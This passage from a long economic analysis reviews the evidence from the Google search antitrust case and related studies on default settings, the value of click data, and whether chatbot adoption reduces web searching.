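That answers the legal objection but does not show how much of Google's dominance came from the contracts. The same uncertainty counted against the plaintiffs when they asked for a more drastic remedy, the sale of Chrome. Miller and Sandrock (2025) note in *Defaulting to the Status Quo* that after two trials Mehta could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to its illegal conduct to justify breaking up the company. In their reading, he thought Google's monopoly was due in large part to a superior product, and that the product's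 quality came more from innovation than from defaults. On this evidence, the contracts may explain anywhere from some to most of Google's dominance, and the two rulings do not narrow that range much.

### What a trial can prove

The court could compel Google to hand over contracts, internal estimates and experiments, and opposing lawyers could question the people who wrote them. Without the trial, researchers would have had little chance of learning about Navboost or the pricing knobs. Google's own documents describe clicks as central to better rankings, and outsiders have good reason to believe this because Google wrote most of the documents without a lawsuit in mind.

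The public still sees only part of this evidence. The published rulings leave out some commercially sensitive figures, including the exact share of search records that Google uses to train RankEmbed. Google also failed to preserve some of its employees' chat messages, although Mehta declined to penalize it for this.

When a court says that plaintiffs did not establish a claim, the claim may be false, or the plaintiffs may have called the wrong witness. Mehta, for example, refused to make Google share its measure of each web page's popularity because the plaintiffs had not shown how far it depended on user data, but the measure may still depend on that data.

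A judge can use the same facts differently depending on the legal question. Miller and Sandrock report that the law professor Erik Hovenkamp criticized Mehta for accepting arguments in 2025 that he had rejected in 2024. One was that letting smaller competitors take over default placements would do harm because their search engines were not as good as Google's. An argument may be too weak to excuse a contract but strong enough to make a judge cautious about the remedy. Still, the two rulings give different impressions of how much better Google is.

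The biggest limitation of this evidence is its timing, since most of the market share figures date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. At the 2023 trial, no witness testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. At the hearing in spring 2025, the first witness discussed chatbots, and they became one of the main subjects.

### Whether the advantage carries over to chatbots

Google does not use click-and-query data for the initial training of its Gemini models. It considered doing so but decided that the benefits did not justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies didn't use such data for initial training either. Google's store of past searches therefore gave it no obvious advantage in developing a model's basic ability to understand and write text.

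The data can still reach a chatbot's answers through grounding. FastSearch retrieves pages for Gemini and draws on RankEmbed, which Google trains partly on clicks. One user's click on a search result can therefore affect which pages are retrieved when Gemini answers someone else. The Gemini app also receives parts of the Knowledge Graph that Google does not offer to outside customers.

How much this helps depends on what people ask. Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, estimated that "a bit more than half" of what its users want to do relies on long-tail, or rare, queries. Google's figure for search was about a third. The two companies may not define a rare query in the same way, and Turley had an interest in stressing how much OpenAI needed Google's data. But it is plausible that ChatGPT receives a larger share of rare queries, because people tend to ask a chatbot longer and more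 specific questions than they type into a search box.

Google turned down OpenAI's request for search results but agreed to supply Meta with results for grounding. OpenAI then set out to answer 80% of its users' queries from its own index. Witnesses called the difficulty it faced the "80–20 problem". A company with enough money can build an index that covers 80% of queries fairly soon. The remaining 20% depend on obscure pages that its crawlers may never have found, and a better language model can't make up for those missing pages.

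Turley said that building a high-quality index would take several years, and that he would want to reconsider the strategy if OpenAI could not build a standalone one within five. He also testified that access to data from Google's index would speed up the work. Eddy Cue of Apple, who was not asking for the data, also thought that chatbots needed only a larger index to compete to be the default in Safari.

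Other companies' experience makes the barrier look lower. Brave, a small browser company, began to answer all queries from its own index after about two years. Perplexity built an index for $10 million and was approaching the point where making it larger would improve quality only "somewhat". That is far less than the $20 billion that Google estimated for Apple, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Brave and Perplexity showed that a company can do without Google's index, but they did not show that it can match Google on the rarest questions.

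A chatbot may also depend less than a person on the order of search results. A person looking at ten links often clicks one of the first few, while a language model can read all ten and use the best. This would make click data less valuable for ranking good pages, but not for finding them.

Mehta found no proof that Google's lead in search data made its AI answers better than those of its competitors. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who testified for the plaintiffs, said his opinion logically implied that a better index would give better grounded answers, but he did not claim that Google's AI products were superior. If anything, the evidence suggested the opposite, since Google's models had no clear lead in factual accuracy or on other technical tests.

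Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the index, because each company's product combines a different model with a different source of search results. A product with a weaker model and a better index could perform as well as its competitors. A more informative test would connect the same language model first to Google's index and then to a smaller one, and compare its answers to questions that are rare, local or about recent events.

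## Measurements of what user data and default settings are worth

The two rulings left open how much of Google's lead comes from data and how much from habit and default settings. Economists have tried to measure both. Some changed people's search engines and recorded what those people did next. Others varied the amount of user data behind a search engine's results, or found cases where it had changed, and checked whether the results got better or worse.

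### Paying Google users to try Bing

The most direct test of habit is a field experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample had 1,461 people, of whom 96% used Google. The researchers randomly divided the Google users into four groups:

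- The control group received instructions about browser bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search engines.
- The active-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then followed steps to set it.
- The default-change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Afterwards the researchers gave them no further instructions.
- The switch-bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default, with no money at stake.

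| Group (all Google users at the start) | Bing's share of searches while payments lasted | Bing's share near the end of the two months |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | about 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% |
| Default change | 73% | 40% |
| Switch bonus | 60% | 22% |

Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect. Only 1.2% of the active-choice group picked Bing, so very few people were using Google just because changing the setting was inconvenient.

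Two weeks of using Bing had a much larger effect. Of the people who switched for the money, 33% kept Bing when they had to choose again. The researchers later asked some of them why, allowing several answers, and two-thirds said Bing was better than they had expected, while 57% said they had got used to it. The second answer slightly weakens the idea that people had simply learned the truth about Bing, because getting used to a product could equally explain loyalty to Google. Allcott and colleagues found that their predicted market shares were almost the same under either interpretation.

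Nobody prompted people in the default-change group to choose again. Among those who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. More people accepted the shorter offer (81%, against 58% for $10 in the two-week group), which accounts for part of the gap between 40% and 22% in the table. Among people who took the money, Bing's share at the end was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the switch-bonus group.

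During the two weeks, Bing got 31% of searches from people paid $1, 64% from those paid $10, but only 74% from those paid $25. Many Google users therefore hardly care which engine they use, while a sizeable minority care a lot.

The Bing users in the sample behaved differently. When they had to choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google immediately. Paying other Bing users to try Google for two weeks first did not increase the number who ended up using it, apparently because they already knew what Google was like. The sample had only 65 Bing users, so these figures are rough.

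Bing had a built-in AI chat feature by then, and participants compared it with Google's, along with other aspects of the two search engines, on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Google users who took the $10 offer initially gave average ratings of −1.43 for overall quality and −0.34 for AI chat, so Google's reputation was evidently weaker in AI chat than in ordinary search. After two weeks, the AI chat rating had risen by 0.64, which put Bing slightly ahead.

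### Choice screens and new defaults

To predict what would happen across the US desktop market, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results. It treats Google and Bing as the only options. In a browser where Google is the default:

Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(perceived quality gap − switching cost)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never reconsider their search engine. S is the fraction of everyone else who would choose Bing, and it rises if Bing seems better or switching gets easier. The estimated φ is 34%, and the estimated switching cost is less than one cent per two weeks. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after trying it. Even this 21-cent difference changes many people's choice because so many are close to indifferent.

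The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time:

| Change | Google's predicted share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch at no cost | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good the other engine is | 79.7% |
| Both of these | 75.8% |
| A choice screen in Chrome | 87.6% |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% |

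If users only paid more attention to their choice of search engine, Google would gain slightly, because some people who use Bing in Microsoft's Edge browser would leave it. If users also had accurate beliefs about Bing, Google's share would fall by 13 points. This is more than the sum of the two separate effects, because to switch to Bing, people have to both open the settings menu and think well enough of Bing to choose it.

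The choice screen in the table resembles the list of search engines that Google had to show Android phone users in the European Union after a European Commission decision in 2018. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), whose work Allcott and colleagues summarise, found that the European screen had small effects. Vásquez Duque (2022) ran a survey experiment in which some people chose a search engine and others started with a default. Choosing made little difference there too, and mistaken beliefs about other search engines contributed significantly to Google's share. The agreement matters because each method has a different weakness. For instance, the American experiment left out phones, which the European evidence covers.

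Making Bing the default everywhere would change far more, but in the model it costs users $73 per person per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to changing the setting. A two-week trial followed by a choice screen avoids most of that cost. Allcott and colleagues concede that this would be difficult to put into practice, and it relies on people learning as much from a default they didn't request as they did from a trial they had agreed to.

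The sample was younger, better educated and better paid than American adults overall, and it had a higher share of Google users. Reweighting it to match the population of computer users led to similar conclusions. The lack of data on phones is a bigger limitation, because changing the default may be harder on them. Three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, one has consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft supplied some of the data.

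### How much clicks improve the results

The trial did not establish where the benefit of more data starts to level off. Researchers usually look for that point using the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks a result (often only the top one counts). Simply comparing popular queries with rare ones is misleading because a query's difficulty also affects the rate. "Facebook login" has an enormous number of past clicks and a high click-through rate, but it is also a very easy query.

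*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) used a web browser's records of more than 500 billion searches on two large search engines. Across all queries, the click-through rate was about 20 percentage points higher for those with the most past clicks. But among about 18,000 fairly new queries that each collected between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks in a year, the rate rose by only about 2 points over the first 1,000 clicks. Most of the 20-point difference therefore seems to reflect easier queries. On one of the two engines, the researchers could also check whether better web pages had appeared in the meantime, and they found too few to matter, since about 98% of clicks went to pages already known to the engine.

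Even a two-point improvement may matter. He and his colleagues give the example of a new search engine that can get within 10 points of the established engines without any click data. An improvement of 2 to 3 points would close 20% to 30% of that gap.

Allcott and colleagues did a similar analysis with Bing's own records. They took 43,991 queries that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year and followed them for another year, to January 2023. People who enter a query later may want something different from those who entered it first. On the day of an earthquake, people want to read about it, but a month later they may only want to check the date, which they can do without clicking. The researchers therefore counted only changes in the click-through rate that they could attribute to a different page taking the top position.

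The click-through rate on the top result rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches for a query. Each doubling is estimated to add about half a percentage point. With Google's data, Bing's rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per 1,000 searches.

These figures come from engines that already had plenty of data. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) studied one that did not, a small, privacy-oriented search engine in Munich called Cliqz. In April 2020 Cliqz generated results for 5,000 queries from German users, first with all its click records, then with 90% of them, and so on down to 0.1%. The ranking software and the index stayed the same throughout. If ten people had clicked on a page after entering a query, the version with half the data counted five clicks and the version with 1%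 counted none.

The researchers then had people rate the top five results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. The raters also saw results from Google and Bing but did not know which engine had produced each list.

For popular queries, Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to reach its best quality, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Cliqz's ratings were much lower and were still rising when it used all its data. Google's ratings were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the sample, so a Cliqz user would often have noticed the difference.

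The experiment probably understates the value of data in one respect, because Cliqz had developed its ranking software with all of its data. A company that had always had less data would have had worse software as well. The experiment only removed data, so it could not show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had received Google's records. Part of the gap on rare queries may come from Google's larger index or better software. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

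The Bing and Cliqz results appear to conflict mostly because they describe different parts of the same curve. A rare query on Cliqz was one that its users entered about once a week. Bing has far more users, and queries with fewer than 100 searches a year made up about 39% of its traffic. On a logarithmic curve, the gain depends on the factor by which the data grow. In Allcott and colleagues' model, Google has about eight times as many desktop searches as Bing, so combining the two would multiply Bing's data by about nine, or slightly more than three doublings. A tiny engine's data on a query might grow from one search to 1,000, or about ten doublings, which would add almost 5 points, compared with 1.3 for Bing.

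Search engines can also reduce the problem of rare queries by grouping those that mean the same thing. Di He and colleagues found that 1.1 billion long-tail queries expressed only about a tenth as many distinct needs. For example, a search engine can use clicks from "Volvo 240 glove compartment hinge" to improve results for "Glovebox hinge 1987 Volvo 240". But an engine with more traffic finds more of these connections, so grouping helps the largest engine too.

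### One person's history and many people's clicks

Schäfer and Sapi's *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023) used Yahoo search records to study whether a search engine learns more from users it already has a lot of data on. According to an earlier version, *Data Network Effects* (2019), the records covered about 80 million searches over 32 days in summer 2010. The study counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result.

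Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo's results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when Yahoo had longer records of those people's other searches. Suppose half the people who search for "jaguar" want the car and half want the animal. Results about each would get equal clicks, but an engine that knows which users often read about cars can learn from the same clicks to show each group what it wants. Schäfer and Sapi conclude that studies of clicks alone may underestimate a large company's advantage. If so, a competitor that received anonymous click totals from Google would miss part of the benefit of Google's data.

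Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found no such advantage from keeping records longer. Under pressure from European regulators, Yahoo cut the time it kept personal search records from 13 months to three in December 2008, and Bing cut its retention from 18 months to six in January 2010. If results had got worse, more people should have repeated their search or tried another engine. Chiou and Tucker therefore used British web traffic to compare visits to search sites before and after each change, with engines that had not changed their policies as a control group. After Bing's change, visits to the average search site fell by an estimated 0.05 percentage points over two months, too little to distinguish from zero.

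This is weaker evidence against the value of data than it first appears. Bing deleted the IP addresses attached to old searches but could have kept its totals of which results people clicked. The change therefore tested the value of long personal histories more than that of clicks. The traffic data also covered only the 20 websites that people most often visited after each search engine, so a modest decline on rare queries would be hard to see. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss small differences in quality. Tucker had received funding from Google for other research.

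In April 2011 Yahoo went back to keeping the records for 18 months, saying it needed more data to personalise its services, which suggests that it valued them. Both findings could still be correct if most of the useful information about a person is in the last few months of records. Google trained RankEmbed on only 70 days of records, which is at least consistent with that.

### What sharing Google's data would change

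Better results attract users to Bing only if people notice the improvement and care about it. To test this, Allcott and colleagues used the browser extension to secretly reverse the order of results on every Bing page for half of the Google users in the $10 switch-bonus group. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, about twelve times the increase Bing would get from Google's data. People noticed, and gave Bing lower ratings than others who had tried it did. Yet Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower, with a margin of error that ranges from no loss to a loss of about 9 points.

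When the researchers combined the two estimates, they predicted that Google's share would be 88.9% if Bing received Google's click data. Most people would never find out that Bing had improved. Even if everyone paid attention and had accurate beliefs about both engines, sharing the data would lower Google's share by less than half a percentage point. The effect remained small when the researchers assumed the strongest reaction to quality that their data allowed. They describe this analysis as more speculative than the experiment because it rests on stronger assumptions about how clicks improve results.

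The estimate is persuasive for Bing in the short run, but the case for sharing data, which Mehta ordered in 2025, rests mainly on other effects. Klein and colleagues, who include one of the economists who developed the tipping model described earlier, expect data sharing to give small companies a reason to invest. Allcott and colleagues do not model investment, so their result is not evidence for or against this. Their result also does not apply to a start-up with almost no clicks of its own. Klein and colleagues call data sharing necessary but probably not sufficient for more competition.

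A company can also come to rely on another company's data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese technology company whose app suggested searches as people typed, with some suggestions coming from the country's leading search engine. In an experiment with more than 2.3 million users, the company stopped using the leader's suggestions for a randomly chosen group. Over 108 days, that group clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often than other users. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but about 4% in the last three or four, as the company's system learned from its own users. A short trial would have made the leader's suggestions look about twice as valuable as they turned out to be. Search suggestions are a simpler product than search results, so a search engine might take much longer to replace another company's data on rare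 queries.

### How much of the lead each explanation covers

Inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality account for about a third of Google's lead over Bing on American desktop computers, by a rough calculation from Allcott and colleagues' figures. In their model, Google has 88.9% of searches and Bing 11.1%, a lead of 77.8 percentage points. If everyone paid attention and knew how good both engines were, most people would still prefer Google, and its lead would be 51.6 points.

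That preference covers everything people like about Google, including its page design, extra features and index quality, as well as familiarity, so it doesn't measure Google's data advantage. Click data must have contributed to some of this over the years, but giving Bing the same data now would remove very little of Google's lead. For an engine as small as Cliqz, the lack of data on rare queries could by itself keep most users away.

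Defaults are worth more to Google than the one-third figure suggests. Making Bing the default in every browser would reduce Google's market share by 39 percentage points, three times as much as removing inattention and mistaken beliefs would. The company that holds the default keeps the users who never reconsider, and other users have little occasion to try a competitor. None of these studies separates the two explanations on phones, where Google's lead is largest.

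Most of the measurements also come from before chatbots mattered. The Yahoo records date from 2010, the British traffic data from 2008 to 2011, and the Cliqz experiment from 2020. Bing's query records end two months after ChatGPT's launch. These studies measure quality by clicks on links or ratings of them, which suits a page of links better than a written answer.

The evidence on beliefs probably applies to chatbots more readily than the evidence on clicks. Google users underestimated Bing because they had never had a reason to use it, and they tried it only when paid. Many people tried ChatGPT even though they weren't paid to and it wasn't their default, so Google's default contracts may protect the company less well from chatbots than they did from Bing.

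## Browsing records of people who start using chatbots

Google loses little when people try ChatGPT if they keep searching as much as before. A chatbot is a substitute for a search engine if using it reduces the number of searches people make, and a complement if it increases that number. Both are plausible, since someone who asks ChatGPT why leaves turn red doesn't need to ask Google too, but someone who asks it for good hiking routes may then search for each route by name. To find out which effect is larger, economists have used browsing panels, which are groups of households that let a company record their web visits over time.

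The main academic studies all use a panel run by Comscore, an American audience-measurement company. Comscore gives households free software or other rewards for installing a program that logs the pages their computers load. The address of a Google results page contains the query, so researchers can count searches and read most of them. They can also tell when someone opened a ChatGPT conversation, but not what it was about, because the page's address doesn't include what the person typed.

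### Comparing earlier with later adopters

Searches change with holidays, school terms and the news, so comparing a household's searches before and after it starts using a chatbot doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect. People who never use chatbots are a poor comparison group too. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that people who became regular chatbot users had been making about 33 searches a week beforehand, compared with 8 for the average panel member, so they probably differ from everyone else in other ways as well.

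Researchers therefore compare people who have started using a chatbot with people who will start later. Suppose Ann's household starts in March and Ben's in September. Between February and June, Ann's searches fall from 40 a week to 30 and Ben's from 38 to 35. Ben has had the same holidays and the same news but no chatbot, so his fall of 3 is an estimate of what would have happened to Ann's searches anyway:

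effect = (30 − 40) − (35 − 38) = −7 searches a week

The researchers do this for each group of households that started using chatbots in the same week, then line up the results by weeks since adoption and average them.

The method assumes that Ann's and Ben's searches would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before March, but not whether they would have continued to. The assumption can fail because people choose when to adopt. If Ann lost her job in March, she might start using ChatGPT to write applications and also search Google for vacancies. Her searches would rise at adoption and fall once she found work, even if ChatGPT replaced none of them. Finding work would only return her searches to their old level. But if she had started looking for work in February, the level measured before adoption would already be too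 high, and the later fall would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

Researchers usually date adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use, to leave out people who only try a chatbot once. This definition also distorts the results, because a household that meets it must have used its computer in all three weeks and is therefore likely to have searched more than normal.

### Fewer searches after five months

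Padilla, Lam and their co-authors studied 2,041 people who started using ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. At the time, nearly all chatbots answered from training data alone. To account for general online activity, the researchers adjusted for how much each person used email, shopping and news sites.

In the first three weeks after they started using a chatbot, people made 18 more searches a week than before. From week 3 to week 19, their searches did not differ detectably from the level before adoption. From week 20, they made 7.1 fewer searches a week than before adoption, a fall of 22%. The margin of error is wide, from almost no fall to about 14 fewer searches a week.

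Padilla and colleagues think the delay occurs because people need time to learn what a chatbot can do for them. They also argue that the delay makes a hidden cause, such as Ann's job loss, less likely, because it would have to coincide with adoption but not reduce searches until five months later. When they replaced the real adoption dates with random ones, the effect disappeared. A university course or project lasting about five months could still produce this pattern, but only if it were common among adopters and rarer among the people who adopted later.

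The researchers also divided searches by type:

| What they counted | Weekly average before adoption | Estimated change from week 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −22% |
| Searches with a question word, such as "how" | 3.8 | −33% |
| Long searches | 6.6 | −37% |
| Searches of one or two words | 5.0 | −29% |
| A website's name plus other words | 1.5 | −27% |
| A website's name alone | 0.8 | −30%, but not distinguishable from zero |
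| Google search ads seen | 14.7 | −13%, but not distinguishable from zero |

Informational searches clearly fell. The estimate for navigational searches, such as "reddit", is a 30% fall, similar to the estimates for other searches, but people made fewer than one a week, too few to tell a real fall from chance. This doesn't support the usual summary that navigational searches did not fall, though that would make sense because chatbots at the time gave no links.

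The last row matters most to Google. The estimate is consistent with chatbots mainly replacing searches that few advertisers bid on, but the true change could be anything from a fall of about 39% to a rise of 13%. It is therefore too early to conclude from these records that the lost searches were worthless to Google.

A 22% fall in searches among adopters could also go unnoticed in Google's totals. The 2,041 adopters were 2.7% of the panel members who stayed active throughout the period. They searched heavily, making roughly 11% of the searches, but a 22% drop in their searches would still lower the panel's total by only about 2.4%. Owners of other websites may notice a change sooner, because adopters also made fewer visits to smaller sites and to education sites.

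### After ChatGPT gained web search

These results date from before ChatGPT could search the web. OpenAI added web search in three steps, and the last, on 5 February 2025, extended it to people without an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) followed 45,386 households from October 2024 to July 2025 to see whether this made a difference. This report uses the paper's 12 November 2026 version.

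During those months, 1,008 households began using ChatGPT regularly. In the first four weeks they made about 9 more searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo than before, but their searches then fell. In weeks 20 to 30 they made 13.8 fewer a week, a 39% drop from the earlier average of 35. The true drop could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The estimate comes almost entirely from the 366 households that started before 5 February, because the data end too soon to follow the others for that long.

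Households that started using a chatbot on or after 5 February, when anyone could use ChatGPT's web search, cut their searches sooner than earlier starters. In weeks 4 to 19 they made about 15 fewer searches a week, while the earlier starters showed almost no change at the same stage. This is consistent with web search making a chatbot a closer substitute for Google. However, the researchers could observe few of the later households for long. When they used only the 54 observed through week 19, the gap between the two groups over the whole period shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5 and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

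Households chose when to start using ChatGPT, so Shi and colleagues do not claim that adopting it caused the 39% fall. For better evidence on cause, they studied 5 February, when households that already used ChatGPT without an account gained web search. OpenAI set that date, so a lost job or a new project is unlikely to explain a change at that moment. The researchers compared 945 households that gained web search with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT.

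Over the next 25 weeks, the study detected no overall difference in how the two groups' searches changed. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of about 3.7 searches a week. The study then split the households at 18.5 searches a week, the median for the ChatGPT group. Those below the median made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 35.8%. Those above it showed a small rise that could easily be due to chance.

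This result seems odd because heavy searchers have more searches to lose. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups search for different things. Before February, heavy searchers more often went from a search engine to social media, and a written answer can't replace watching a YouTube video or joining a Reddit discussion. Light searchers more often went to online tools, such as maths solvers, whose work ChatGPT can do. When the researchers tested this directly, they estimated that visits from search engines to such tools fell by 46% with one method and 10% with another, but the second estimate was not distinguishable from zero. Their explanation is reasonable but still mostly a guess.

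The size of the fall among light searchers is also puzzling. They added only 0.11 recorded ChatGPT sessions a week, or about one every nine weeks. If those extra sessions accounted for the whole change, each would have replaced 34 searches. Web search in ChatGPT may have made their existing conversations more useful. Comscore's data also include very few conversations by people without an account, so the real increase in use was probably larger. Shi and colleagues call the statistical tests exploratory because they chose the split and the method after comparing alternatives.

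The overall result of zero also does not show that ChatGPT has no effect on search. These households had used ChatGPT before February, so they may already have switched to it for the searches it could replace without web access. If Gemini was replacing searches at the same rate in the comparison group, searches would have fallen equally in both groups and the comparison would show no difference.

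### Why an earlier draft reported a 9.4% fall

A different estimate from the same project appeared in July 2026, when PPC Land reported that wider access to ChatGPT's web search had reduced searches by 9.4%, and by 17% after twenty weeks. The figures came from an earlier draft, which pooled all three dates on which OpenAI had widened access. The draft compared households that gained web search with households that had never used ChatGPT or Claude, and found that searches fell by 3.14 a week from an average of 33.5.

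Chatbot users may be gradually changing their habits with or without a new feature such as web search, while people who have never used a chatbot are not. A difference between the two groups may therefore come from that change rather than from web search. Gemini users are a better comparison group because they had also taken up a chatbot, but comparing against them may remove some of the effect that readers care about.

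The earlier draft also had a narrower test comparing people with ChatGPT accounts, who gained access to its web search in December, with people without accounts. After twenty weeks, the account holders searched 8.2% less. This comparison is fairer than the main one because both groups knew ChatGPT, but the people without accounts also gained access after about seven weeks.

A fall of 3.14 searches a week is within the margin of error of the November result, so the two versions don't flatly contradict each other. But the November version also has a second estimate, with all 18 weeks before the change as its baseline rather than only the last one. A fall of 3.14 is outside that estimate's margin of about 2 searches a week. The 9.4% figure is therefore not good evidence of how web search in ChatGPT affected Google.

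### Visits to other websites

Publishers want to know whether chatbots send them visitors too. Shi and colleagues counted how often a visit to an outside site followed each kind of use:

| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | One query | One session |
| Number in the data | 61.7 million | 409,133 |
| Share with at least one outside visit | 31.1% | 5.4% |
| Outside visits divided by units of use | 0.51 | 0.41 |

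A session is one conversation, and it ends when the household leaves it for more than an hour. Sessions and queries are different units, since someone may ask ChatGPT a dozen questions in one session or type four queries into Google to meet one need. Grouping Google queries into sessions widens the gap. Between 55% and 83% of Google sessions led to an outside visit, depending on what else people were browsing at the time. The gap also remained when the researchers compared the same household's use of both services.

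People also use ChatGPT for tasks that give them no reason to click on anything, such as shortening an email. The researchers could not separate these requests from searches, so the gap only partly reflects how well ChatGPT refers people to sources.

The last row of the table, calculated from the researchers' totals, calls for more caution. Dividing all visits by all sessions gives 0.41 for ChatGPT, not far below Google's 0.51. Perhaps a few sessions led to very many visits. More likely, many visits came from conversations that the records missed, since only 56% of the regularly observed households that visited ChatGPT were ever recorded opening a conversation while logged in. The 5.4% describes the sessions that Comscore captured, and ChatGPT's true rate could be different.

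ChatGPT's referrals also go to different kinds of websites than Google's. The share going to ad-supported websites was 27.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google, while reference works, academic publishers and software tools received larger shares.

Industry figures use still other units. SparkToro, which sells audience research software, counted 0.36 clicks to the open web per US Google query in 2024, using browsing data from Datos. Datos sells such data and belongs to Semrush, whose software helps companies rank higher in search results. The marketing firm Momentic calculated 1.4 outgoing visits per ChatGPT user in March 2025, using estimates from Similarweb, which sells web-traffic data. This per-user figure rises if people use ChatGPT more often, even if they don't click more each time.

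All these companies sell to businesses that want visitors from search engines or chatbots, so they benefit when that traffic looks important. Their counts may still be accurate, but neither figure comes from tracking the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, so neither can show whether ChatGPT replaces searches.

### People who use both

The best-known evidence that chatbots complement search comes from Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026). *Beyond Search* studied 4,394 people in the Comscore panel who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024. Their searches rose around the time of adoption and then gradually declined. The number of different websites they visited also rose and stayed higher for several weeks. The researchers followed people for only 12 weeks, and the results for the last few weeks varied so much that the researchers drew no firm conclusion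 about cause.

They also found that people searched more in weeks when they used chatbots more. A week with one chatbot visit had about 6.6 more search visits than a week with none. This is weak evidence that chatbots lead people to search, because someone with a report to write will use both more that week.

Gholami and colleagues also had more detailed data from 308 Chrome users, who in 2025 installed software that recorded whole pages, including their conversations with chatbots. Among those who used chatbots, only about 8% of browsing sessions included one, and most of these also included a search engine. People visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions with both, compared with 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine. When people switched from one tool to the other and did not go back during that session, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot. The participants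 were recruited mainly through Facebook advertisements and had to use Windows and shop online, so they may not be typical.

In the Comscore records, Shi and colleagues also found a visit to or from Google, Bing or Yahoo within half an hour of 79% of ChatGPT sessions, but chatbot activity near only 3% of Google sessions. Chatbot users evidently still use search engines. This doesn't show that the two are complements, because ChatGPT may be replacing some searches. Someone planning a holiday might ask ChatGPT two questions and make four searches, when without ChatGPT they might have made eight.

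Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to get round the problem that people choose whether and when to start using ChatGPT. They needed an instrument, something that makes a household more likely to use ChatGPT but has no other connection with later changes in its browsing. They used the household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because a later event such as a job loss in 2024 could not have affected it. A language model rated how far ChatGPT could take over the activities on each website. Households that had spent more time on highly rated sites, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, were more likely to use ChatGPT later.

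Adopting ChatGPT lowered the share of browsing time spent on search sites by an estimated 17.7 percentage points, based on a comparison of 2024 with 2022 in 42,886 households. This does not show that people made fewer searches, because the same method implies that total browsing time rose to about 3.5 times its earlier level. For example, if a household's weekly browsing rose from 10 hours to 35 while the share spent on search sites fell from 25% to 7.3%, it would still spend about 2.5 hours a week on them.

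The estimate is also hard to believe as an average, because google.com and bing.com together took less than 16% of browsing time in 2021, so a typical household did not have 17.7 points to lose. Given the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from about 2 points to more than 30, and the estimate applies only to households whose decision to use ChatGPT depended on their earlier browsing. The instrument may also fail in some cases. For example, a teenager who used Quizlet heavily in 2021 may have left school by 2024, and would then look up less and play more games even without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing households of similar age and income in the same region, and they found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's launch.

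Their data also show people turning to Google around the time they use ChatGPT. In the half-hours when households used ChatGPT, google.com's share of their browsing time was 16 percentage points higher than among similar households that never used it.

### Substitute or complement

Most of the disagreement goes away once the results are in order of time:

| Study and group | First weeks | Later |
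|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues, 2,041 new users, 2022–2023 | 18.4 more searches a week | 7.1 fewer (22%) from week 20 |
| Gholami and colleagues, 4,394 new users, 2023–2024 | Short-lived rise | Too variable to tell, and ends at week 12 |
| Shi and colleagues, 1,008 new users, 2024–2025 | 8.8 more | 13.8 fewer (39%) in weeks 20 to 30 |
| Shi and colleagues, 945 existing users who gained web search in 2025 | No detectable change over 25 weeks | 3.7 fewer (36%) among light searchers, averaged over the same 25 weeks |

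All three groups of new users searched more at first. The first 12 weeks of data give no reason to call chatbots a substitute for search, but the two studies that followed users for longer both found a later fall in searching. Gholami and colleagues' results are similar to the early results of those two studies.

The early rise in searches is weaker evidence that chatbots complement search than it seems. Some of it comes from the rule that people count as adopters only if they use a chatbot three weeks in a row. In Padilla and colleagues' data, visits to email, shopping and news sites also rose in those weeks, by an estimated 23%, though chatbots had little to do with them. Searches rose by 56%, so the rule probably doesn't explain the whole increase. People may start using a chatbot because they have a lot to find out, or they may search to check its answers. Either reason could be temporary,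 and there is no sign in the records that the rise lasts.

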